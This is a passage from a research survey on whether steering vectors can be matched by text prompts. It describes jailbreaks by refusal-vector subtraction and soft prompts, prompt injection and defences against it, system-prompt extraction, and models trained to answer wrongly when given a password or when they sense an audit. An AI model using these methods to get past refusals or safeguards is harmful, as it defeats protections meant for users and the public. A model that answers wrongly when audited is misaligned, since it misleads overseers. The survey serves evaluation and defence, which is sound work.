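The nonsense tokens affect the output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the outputs generally changed more for the evil twins than for the original prompts. A twin may also produce output similar to the original's through different internal states, as happened in some of the steering experiments. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites an earlier finding that machine-made prompts often follow different activation paths through the layers than comparable natural text.

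To turn a vector into text with the same objective, the company could have the steered model write the 100 answers and then search for a text prompt that makes them probable in the unsteered model. Melamed and colleagues started only from text prompts. In a small test, they fit soft prompts to a text prompt's answers, and with enough answers the soft prompt's outputs converged to those of the text prompt. Going from text to vectors is easier because gradient descent can move a vector by any amount.

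### Searching for text that produces an activation

Another approach is to ignore the output and look for text that moves the model's activations where the vector would have moved them. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to search for text that is both readable and effective. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

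$$f(t) - \lambda \times (\text{average surprise per token of } t)$$

where $f(t)$ measures how strongly the text $t$ produces the desired activation. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, so natural text scores low. EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own value of $\lambda$. In every round it makes 32 altered copies of each prompt and keeps the best candidate for each $\lambda$. The user ends up with a range of texts from fluent to gibberish and can choose among them.

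Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. They used EPO to search for 12-token prompts whose activations pointed as far as possible in each direction, and compared the results with the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The prompts went further than any of those passages when gibberish was allowed, but the passages did slightly better when the prompts had to be about as natural as ordinary text. Activations were hardest to move in the middle layers, where researchers often add steering vectors.

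A text can move an activation far along the steering direction without reproducing the effect of steering. Suppose the original activation is (2, 1) and steering adds (0, 3), so the target is (2, 4). A text that produces (−7, 9) goes further in the steering direction than the target does, but it is 10.3 away from the target because the first entry has changed too. Pythia-12B's residual stream has 5,120 entries, and EPO's objective constrains the activation in only one direction.

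In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search on 205 features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma and Llama models. They added two ways to change more than one token at a time. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 rounds. In the other, a second language model fills in everything except the tokens that activate the feature most and a few others chosen at random. They counted only reasonably natural text, and the second version activated the feature more strongly than the best example from a training corpus in 96.9% of cases.

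Readable text can therefore activate most of these features at least as strongly as text normally does. Steering often pushes a feature well beyond its normal range, and the benchmark doesn't show whether text can activate it that strongly. *ADAPT* (2026), a later method for the same problem, reports that stronger penalties on unnatural text hindered the search across all the features it tested.

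The German-answer experiment described earlier is a more direct attempt to replace a steering vector with text. Akar used GCG to minimise the squared distance between the prompted and steered activations. This avoids the problem in the example above, because a difference in any entry counts as an error. Akar compared the activations at several formatting tokens, which are the same after every query. Using several gives a stronger signal than using one.

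### Having a model describe the vector

Description methods feed the vector into a language model and have the model describe it. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) do this for soft prompts with a method called InSPEcT. They run the model on the soft prompt and copy the activations from one layer. They then give the same model a second prompt, which lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with placeholder tokens. They replace the activations at the placeholders with the copied ones, and the model continues the list with a description of the soft prompt's task.

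Ramati and colleagues tested this on two Llama chat models with soft prompts for classifying text. They measured how many of the task's class labels appeared in each model's description, and how many words it shared with descriptions written by people or ChatGPT. The best descriptions named every class and had a word-overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. For a soft prompt that sorted news articles, the model wrote "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" Descriptions were better for soft prompts that were longer or did their task well.

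These scores don't penalise invented details. One description of the news task added "Politics", which isn't among its four classes. A description of the task that separates subjective from objective sentences added "neutral". Both descriptions name all the real classes, so they get full marks on the first measure. Someone who didn't already know the task couldn't tell which classes were real.

Descriptions can still reveal something the task's name doesn't. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words happen to occur with certain answers, so a model can guess the answer without understanding the sentences. When these words appeared in a soft prompt's description, the model's predictions were biased towards the corresponding answers, but there was no bias on average when the words were absent.

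Unlike InSPEcT, which uses the model as it is, LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to read activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a commercial language model first writes prompts that set up some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about them. Researchers give the prompts to the target model and record its activations, then train a second model to answer the questions from the activations alone. The review lists generalisation as a weakness, since the trained model may do poorly on activations unlike those in its training data.

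*Activation Oracles* (2025) tries to fix this by training on more varied tasks and testing on very different ones. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. If a customer has written "I am furious", an oracle that recovers those words can correctly report that the customer is angry without detecting how the model represents anger.

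An oracle can also answer correctly by guessing. The blog post *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports that the original oracle for Qwen3-8B answered 60% of yes/no questions about fictional people correctly without receiving any activations. The post's much smaller oracle, made of trained steering vectors, fell to chance without activations. On open-ended questions about the same people, where guessing rarely works, the smaller oracle got between 6.8% and 11.5% right, depending on how the activations were collected.

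Recovered text is mostly not a problem for steering vectors, because a bare vector has no surrounding text to reconstruct. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a sparse autoencoder feature from its direction alone, without example texts. The trained model can describe unseen features, including those from other models if an adapter converts their directions. Descriptions may still be guesses, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) says the explanations from current methods are sometimes incomplete or factually wrong. One check is to swap in a different activation and see whether the output changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests its method this way, though that method ranks candidate phrases instead of writing free text.

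### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) come closest to combining the two aims. One model describes an activation in text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so nobody needs to know the right description in advance, and descriptions that omit important information score worse.

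*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains why a description that can be used to rebuild an activation doesn't also work as a prompt. The model that reads the description is a shortened and retrained copy of the original. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt and produces an activation, which a learned formula then multiplies by a matrix and adds to a vector to get the reconstruction.

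For example, suppose the retrained copy's activation after reading the description is (1, 2), and the formula doubles each entry and then adds (3, 0). The reconstruction is (5, 4). If the original activation was also (5, 4), the description gets a perfect score. But when a user types the same description into the unmodified model, neither the retrained copy nor the formula is involved, so the model's activation may be far from (5, 4).

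The score also doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The second model only needs enough information to tell this activation apart from others, so in principle a false statement that always goes with the same activation could score as well as a true one. The reconstruction score alone doesn't push descriptions towards ordinary meanings, but starting training from Claude's summaries of the preceding text should.

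### Using a description as a prompt

The evidence on whether descriptions work as prompts is mixed. Ramati and colleagues say that InSPEcT doesn't produce replacements for soft prompts. A soft prompt for classification makes the model output a label, while a description such as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" may not. They suggest that future work edit a description, convert it back into a soft prompt and test how performance changes.

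Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o an automatically written description of each feature, along with the examples that activated it most, and asked for a text that would activate it strongly. GPT-4o's text activated the feature more strongly than the best existing example for only 17.3% of features. The researchers found that some of the descriptions were too broad or misleading. For example, one feature responded mostly to the number "1", which its description didn't make clear. A newer model might do better, but no writer can make up for a wrong description without testing whether the text activates the feature.

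The AxBench results suggest the opposite, because instructions written from descriptions of features did far better than the feature vectors. But AxBench doesn't penalize a prompt for leaving out any side effects of the vector that the description doesn't mention, such as shorter or more cautious answers.

In a direct test, one model would describe a steering vector and another would turn the description into an instruction. Researchers would then measure the divergence between the instructed and steered models' next-token probabilities. They could try to reduce it with a GCG search starting from the instruction, as Melamed and colleagues started theirs from GPT-4's guesses. If the divergence fell a lot, the description would have missed or misstated part of what the vector does.

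### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a text that works, it shows that the vector can be turned back into text, at least by the measure used. A failed search doesn't prove that no such text exists, because deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete in general, and the methods above check only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

Experiments with a known solution show that these searches can miss it. In Melamed and colleagues' main experiment, the original prompt always matched its own outputs perfectly, but in all 100 cases the search that started from GPT-4's guess ended with a worse match. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers when a secret password appeared in the prompt. EPO found the password in 5.1% of attempts when it was one token long, but never when it was two or three tokens long, because a search that changes one token at a time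 gets no signal from a partly correct password.

The search result also depends on luck. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron, starting from different random prompts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who stopped after one unlucky run would have greatly underestimated how strongly text can activate the neuron.

Searching for a prompt can be easier when the target is inside the model rather than in its output. Another of Graham and colleagues' models gave wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that the model was being audited. EPO failed to find such prompts when the researchers optimized for the wrong answers directly. They then used example prompts to find a direction in the activations that signalled an audit, and optimized for that direction instead. The resulting prompts triggered the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.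 This is encouraging for replacing a steering vector with text, since the vector already supplies a direction to optimize for.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no text prompt matches the target if the same search succeeds on comparable targets that text is known to reach. Mishra and colleagues had such a control, because SipIt recovered the test prompts from unsteered states and failed only on the steered ones. The same control would work for output probabilities. Suppose a search reduces the divergence to about 4 when the target answers come from a text prompt. If it also reaches about 4 when the answers come from a steered model, the result gives no sign that steering does something text can't. If it stays at 40 over many runs with different starting points and prompt lengths, that would be evidence that text can't match the steered model, though not proof.

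## What do these results mean for attacks and defences?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers can often switch the refusals off by subtracting a single vector from the activations. Some people infer from such results that if changing the activations makes a model misbehave, a user with text-only access can make it do the same.

Mishra and colleagues argue that a successful steering attack doesn't show that some prompt would also work, because steering can put a model into states that no text produces. They compare steering to a brain–computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation, bypassing the person's own control of it.

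Proving that no prompt can reproduce the internal state created by an intervention doesn't show that the model is safe from text attacks. An attacker just needs a harmful answer, whatever internal state produces it. Only experiments can show whether a text attack works on a given model.

### One text attack compared with steering

Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to seven open models. They tried each request with no attack, with a simple text-only attack, and with steering. The table shows how often attempts counted as successes in each condition.

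| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Inferring a text vulnerability from the steering results would have been right for the first six models but wrong for the last, where steering nearly always worked and the text attack never did. This one case shows that the inference can fail.

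Mishra and colleagues used a crude test for refusals, matching set phrases in the answers, so a vague or garbled answer with none of those phrases could count as a success. This may partly explain why the smallest Qwen model appears to comply with more than half of the requests without any attack. It could also inflate the results for steering, which can make answers incoherent.

### Training against changed activations

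The last model in the table had gone through latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used to make refusals harder to break. Training alternates between an attack and a repair. For a harmful request $x$, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the residual stream that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible. The repair then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that it gives the refusal $y$ in spite of that change:

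$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x, \delta, \tilde y), \qquad \min_\theta\, L(\theta, x, \delta^*, y)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations in four layers, and only at the prompt's tokens. They also trained the model to keep its usual behaviour on harmless conversations.

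They then tested Llama-3-8B with six kinds of text attack, including plain harmful requests. The most successful one worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after a combination of refusal training, training against changed input embeddings and latent adversarial training. The combination reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, but hardly affected how often the model answered harmless requests.

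These results suggest that vulnerability to internal attacks and to text attacks has partly the same causes. The internal changes used in training almost certainly matched no text, yet learning to withstand them made the model better at withstanding text attacks. Finding these changes also took little computation. On Llama-2-7B, a method that trained the model on text attacks needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model.

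Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the protection, so the 0.0% in Mishra and colleagues' table applies only to one text attack. Steering may still work on the model because it goes beyond the changes used in training. Mishra and colleagues steered the answer as well as the prompt, and their vector didn't have to stay within the training limit.

### Internal attacks as a stress test

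In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) defend a weaker version of the disputed inference. Searching for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because someone may later find a more effective prompt. Che and colleagues propose testing models by tampering with their activations or weights, much as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use.

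One study used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B "unlearn" hazardous biology. It tested 65 models, eight from each method and one already published, against each of 11 attacks. Five attacks used only text. The other six changed the input embeddings, changed the activations in one layer, deleted some of the weights, or fine-tuned the weights in one of three ways.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Guessing gives about 25%.

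| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The last method resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently. For six of the eight methods, one fine-tuning step on 64 texts about harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. That step can hardly have taught the models the hazardous material, so they must still have had much of it.

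Models that were more vulnerable to changed embeddings or activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Che and colleagues then used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the strongest text attack would do on a model. When the four could include tampering attacks, the predictions improved from $r$ = 0.77 to $r$ = 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. Tampering attacks didn't consistently help to predict how well the average text attack would do.

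Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a text attack that it had kept secret from most of the researchers. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

This estimate comes from changing the model's weights. The attacks on embeddings and activations were correlated with text attacks but didn't provide a similar ceiling. The ceiling has been observed but not proven, and it can be far too high. For example, on the model with representation rerouting, text attacks gained 2 percentage points and tampering gained 40.

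Che and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues can both be right, because the first compare attack success rates across many models, while the second prove theorems about whether a prompt can reproduce the internal states that one steering vector produces in one model. Suppose that tampering raises one model's rate of harmful answers by 40 points and another's by 10, while the best text attacks raise them by 15 and 3. The tampering results correctly predict which model is more vulnerable to text. They could do so even if every text attack works through internal states that tampering never produces, because both results may depend on how thoroughly training removed the harmful behaviour.

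The evidence is weaker for refusals, which most steering attacks target. Che and colleagues repeated their experiment on nine models, eight of which were trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of their five text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Fine-tuning beat the best of those text attacks on eight of the nine models. It didn't generally beat a commercial multi-turn text attack, so even an estimate from fine-tuning can be too low. All the models in both experiments were versions of Llama-3-8B, and other model families may behave differently.

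### Soft-prompt attacks on open models

An attacker who can feed vectors directly into a model can train a soft prompt to break its refusals. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) showed in *Soft Prompt Threats* that this works well when the attacker has the model's weights. They left the weights unchanged and trained only a few input vectors.

Soft prompt attacks succeeded at least once during training on at least 99.4% of the harmful requests for each of four open models. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 100% by this measure, but 68.5% when only the first answer that began as intended counted. A single soft prompt trained on half of the requests also worked on nearly 100% of the other half over repeated attempts. Soft prompts overcame refusals at least as often as fine-tuning did, with less computation.

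Schwinn and colleagues also used soft prompts to recover facts from models that had supposedly unlearned them. The soft prompts extracted much more than direct questions did. But sampling many answers to the same question was also surprisingly effective, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

These models are now old, but the attack remained useful. Che and colleagues included it in their tests of newer unlearning methods, and found that each method was vulnerable to at least one of their attacks. Anyone who downloads a model's weights should be able to run such attacks, so a low success rate for text attacks is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Users of an ordinary chat service can't run them, because the service converts their text into embeddings itself. A service that accepts vectors from users would let them do so.

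### Defensive tokens

On a hosted service, only the developer can change the model's internals. Developers can use this advantage for defence by adding vectors that have no exact counterpart in text.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained a soft prompt of five vectors to make models ignore such instructions. The model's provider would release the vectors with the model, and application developers could put them before the input when security matters and omit them otherwise.

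Half of the training examples contained an injected instruction. Training adjusted the vectors until the model responded to the user's request as it would have without the injection. Chen and colleagues tested this defence on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first three columns of the table show how often different injections succeeded, averaged over the models. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the defended model's ordinary answers to those of a version of GPT-4.

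| Defence | Largest benchmark | Optimised attacks | Attacks on tool use | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 29.8% |
| Text reminder of the user's task | 11.0% | 99.8% | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| Text found by automated search | 20.6% | 69.5% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Five trained vectors | 0.24% | 48.8% | 5.2% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.20% | 28.8% | 0.6% | 28.1% |

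The vectors stopped nearly all of the hand-written injections in the largest benchmark and hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers. They did much worse against attackers who knew the vectors and used the model's gradients to search for text that defeats them. These attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 73.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. They usually require access to the model's weights, so the risk is greatest for open models.

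On Llama-3-8B, the text found by automated search resisted injections about as well as the vectors did on most of the benchmarks. However, on one of them, the text made ordinary answers much worse. The share that a judge preferred fell from 50% to 1.1% with the text, but was 51.6% with the vectors.

Chen and colleagues report that their vectors are more than 100 times as large as the embeddings of real tokens, measured by the sum of their entries' absolute values. They take this as a sign that ordinary tokens are unlikely to work as well. Vectors that large are far from any real token, but different input vectors can lead to similar behaviour. The failure of the prompts found by search is more direct evidence, although a better search might find better ones.

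The vectors aren't meant to stop attacks by users themselves. Chen and colleagues exclude both jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around the model's safety training, and attempts to extract hidden data.

### Steering that resists hostile prompts

A developer may also want to stop a model from doing something even when users insist. Wu and colleagues tested whether their RePS steering vectors could do this. RePS trains each vector so that adding it makes a concept appear in the model's answers and subtracting it keeps the concept out.

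In the first test, the system prompt told the model to avoid a concept, while users made requests meant to elicit it. Prompting worked better than steering. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.258 out of 2 and subtracting the vector scored 1.031. The score combines absence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request.

The order changed in a second test, with attacks that told the model outright not to follow the system prompt. This test used 20 rules about the form of the answer, and Wu and colleagues tried placing the written instruction both before and after the user's message:

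| Model | Instruction before | Instruction after | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 or 0.518, depending on the layer |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Written instructions protected the larger models less. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that follows instructions better is also more likely to obey an instruction to ignore its system prompt. The user's message can't cancel a steering vector in the same way, because the vector isn't an instruction in the text. The vector still has to be applied at the right layer, since it did slightly worse than the written instruction at one of the two layers tested in Gemma-2-9B.

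In another attack, users filled a long prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. Steering Gemma-3-12B worked much better than putting an instruction at the start of the prompt, but only about as well as putting one after the user's message. However, Wu and colleagues warn that models tend to reveal an instruction placed there.

Both attacks aimed to defeat written instructions. An attacker who knew about the vector might look for text that pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Thompson and colleagues showed through their searches that text can move activations a long way in a chosen direction, so resistance to these two attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to one designed to counter the vector.

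The tests also don't measure how steering affects a model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues found that steering every token strongly enough to make a model resist users can ruin its maths. Their prompt-only vectors are a better candidate for this kind of defence, because they keep most of the resistance and do less damage to other abilities.

### Limits on activations

Adding a vector everywhere changes harmless answers as well as harmful ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore change only activations that leave a normal range.

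The method starts from the observation that many jailbreaks ask a model to play a harmful character. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activation for roles the models fully adopted from the average for their default behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely a model's behaviour matches its usual helpful assistant.

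Activation capping then sets a minimum for this measure. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose that $v$ is (1, 0) and $\tau$ is 5. The cap leaves an activation of (7, 2) unchanged, because its first entry is already above 5, but changes (3, 2) to (5, 2). If a conversation's activations stay above the minimum along $v$ at every capped layer and token, the model gives exactly the same answers as it would without the cap. When the cap changes activations, it can do so on generated tokens as well as the prompt, so a stored prefix can't generally replace it.

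Lu and colleagues tested capping on 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen3-32B and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful role and a harmful question. Without capping, such attacks produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time in the three models they studied. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. If the rate started at 80%, about 32% of answers would still be harmful.

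They found no loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But they chose the layers and the minimum to best balance performance on these tests against resistance to jailbreaks, so results on new tests could be somewhat worse. The tests also didn't measure whether capping interferes with legitimate role-play. It might, since requests to write in a particular voice were among those that moved the models away from the default assistant.

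A cap set for English doesn't fit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's default state in 31 languages and found that only English was above the English minimum. In the other 30, the cap would change the model's activations during ordinary conversation, generally most in languages with little text on the web.

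The axis also differs between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate measurements in English. Yoo and colleagues measured how far the cap would move the activations but didn't test how it would affect the answers. The cap could make answers worse in these languages, or make the model safer but somewhat reduce the quality of its answers. They suggest setting a separate minimum for each language.

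### Instructions that the model can't quote

Companies often want to keep their system prompts secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study in which 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to users extracting the system prompt. Wu and colleagues' finding that models can reveal written instructions is one argument for replacing them with a steering vector or a trained soft prompt, since the model's context would then contain no written instructions to repeat.

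A company can't keep its system prompt secret by replacing it with vectors that are exactly equivalent to the text. Pustovit proved that a model given the prompt as a stored cache of keys and values behaves exactly as if the text were there, so it would repeat the instructions just as readily when a user asked for them. The same is true of any other replacement that gives identical output probabilities. To keep the instructions secret, the vectors have to reproduce the behaviour the company wants but not the model's ability to recite the instructions.

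A vector trained only on examples of good answers might do this, but it can lose details such as a required number of sections. A company with many specific rules would therefore probably have to keep some of them in text.

Preventing quotation also doesn't prevent every kind of leak. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts it as leakage when a user reconstructs the prompt's meaning, even in different words and over several questions. A user who notices that a shop's assistant never mentions competitors can work out the rule without seeing it. An attacker could also collect the steered model's answers and search for a prompt that makes them probable, as Melamed and colleagues did with answers to ordinary prompts.

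The benefit is clearer for passwords and other private data, which a vector trained on style or policy doesn't need to contain. But removing such data from the system prompt gives the same protection without steering. Wu and colleagues' suppression scores measure whether a model follows a hidden rule, not how well users could guess the rule from its answers.

### What to report for each level of access

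Mishra and colleagues ask evaluators to report separately how often text attacks succeed and how easily someone with internal access can control the model. A single jailbreak score would hide the difference they found in Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training, when text attacks succeeded 0% of the time and activation steering succeeded 91% of the time.

More than two levels of access matter in practice, and each calls for different tests:

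| Access | Who has it | What an evaluation should report |
|---|---|---|
| Only documents or web pages that the model reads | Outsiders | Success of hand-written and optimised injections, with the application's defences switched on |
| Text prompts | Users of a hosted service | Success of several text attacks, including attacks designed for the defence in use |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Some business customers | Success after fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data |
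| Weights and activations | Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Success of steering, soft prompts and fine-tuning, with removable defences switched off |

A person who runs the model can leave out defences such as defensive tokens, steering vectors and activation caps. Latent adversarial training changes the model's weights, so it can't be left out, but fine-tuning may undo it. Che and colleagues used tampering to break all the refusal-trained models they tested, including one with latent adversarial training.

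For a hosted model, an evaluator can use tampering to estimate how harmful undiscovered text attacks might be. The report should label the result as an estimate and give it alongside the success rate of the best known text attack. If text attacks succeed 3% of the time and fine-tuning succeeds 60% of the time, only the 3% has been shown to be achievable by users. The 60% is a reason to keep searching for better text attacks, and it would directly measure the risk if the weights leaked.

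A report should also give enough detail for others to interpret its success rates. Schwinn and colleagues' success rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 68.5% to 100% when they counted repeated attempts, so a report should state how many attempts an attacker gets. It should explain how the evaluators recognised a harmful answer and include a sample that people have checked, because even an automatic judge that reads the whole answer can be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes their judge reported were false. For a defence, the report should give the loss of ability at the setting that produced the safety result, and give both measurements for every language the service supports.

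## What does the difference mean for the control users have?

How much control ordinary users have over a model also depends on their access to it. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can control them only through text, as noted in NDIF's *The Fabric*, which describes an academic service for experiments on open models. Goedecke notes in a 2026 blog post that only OpenAI could offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5, whereas users can steer open-weight models themselves.

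### What users could lose

If steering has an effect that no text can produce, users of a hosted model can get that effect only if the provider offers steering. Experiments so far haven't clearly shown such an effect on behaviour, as opposed to internal states.

If a text equivalent exists but is very hard to find, users are still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. Search methods such as GCG need the model's gradients, so a user of a closed model has to guess, or hope that a prompt found on an open model also works on the closed one. But once somebody finds the text, any user can paste it into a chat window.

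The length of a prompt matters less, unless the prompt is very long. *On representation steering* calculates that a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model once the whole conversation is a few thousand tokens long. A page of instructions therefore adds little computation, but a prompt that filled the context window would leave no room for the user's question.

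Users can also miss out on an effect that a short prompt would produce, because they don't think to ask for it. The slider studies below suggest that this is common.

### What is available in late 2026

The interpretability company Goodfire used to let customers steer Llama models by changing features found with sparse autoencoders. It has deprecated the demo and API, according to a notice added in February 2026 to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, its announcement of the service. Its current product, advertised in *Build AI models the way you write software*, is for teams that develop their own models, who must request access. Anthropic once let selected developers test steering with some of Claude's internal features, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*.

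The public can still steer some open models on the website Neuronpedia. As Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains, users choose features, set the strength of each with a slider, and see the normal and steered replies side by side. They can also upload their own vectors, and programs can send up to 240 steering requests an hour. NDIF is free and allows any change to a model's internal computation, but it is open only to education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator.

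Some server software accepts soft prompts. If the operator enables the option, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can take input vectors in place of text or mixed with it. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns operators to enable this option only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program.

### A flaw in handling submitted vectors

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, published in November 2025, describes a more serious problem with this option. A user could send vLLM a malicious file of embeddings that crashed the server and might let the attacker run code on it.

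The attack used a compact file format that lists only the non-zero numbers and their positions. Suppose a file declares a list of ten numbers but gives a value for position 5,000. A program that doesn't check the position will write the value outside the memory set aside for the list. vLLM didn't check these files well enough, and a new version of PyTorch, which it used to load them, had turned off its own check by default. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1, and OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

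The repair took several attempts. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) reports that the first fix only turned the option off by default, so attackers could still crash servers that had it on. A later check could fail when a user sent several sets of embeddings at once. NixOS's *vLLM* lists that flaw as fixed in version 0.26.0.

This is an ordinary software flaw, unrelated to how language models respond to unusual vectors. Any program that opens complicated files from strangers can have this kind of flaw, but a service that accepts only text doesn't have to load such files.

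### Steering from a plain request

Goodfire's service included Auto Steer, which turned a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's features. It generated examples with and without the requested behaviour, found features that distinguished them, and chose a new value for each feature.

*Mind the Coherence Gap*, a forum post by an outside user, reports a week-long test of Auto Steer from January 2025, with ten goals and 30 prompts for each. Auto Steer lowered the answers' coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and changed the behaviour less than a plain instruction did. When steered to be more creative, one model began a story about a magical forest with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

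*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used 14 goals and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A judge model scored the written reasoning out of 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Correct, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Correct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
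| Plain instruction | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction gave the best balance. However, the instruction hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, which may be one reason it did no harm. Auto Steer chose its own steering strengths, so these results don't show what users could achieve with weaker steering.

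### Sliders for users

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) lets users steer a small Qwen model with up to three sliders as it rewrites a text. To create the sliders, the interface has the model write 30 versions of the text and finds the directions in which its activations differ most across those versions. Another model then gives each direction a name, such as "Formality".

Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. The median rating for mental demand, on a seven-point scale, was 2 with the sliders and 5 with typing. Each text took an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with typing. Participants felt about equally successful with both methods. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typing, and they split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred typing liked being able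 to say exactly what they wanted.

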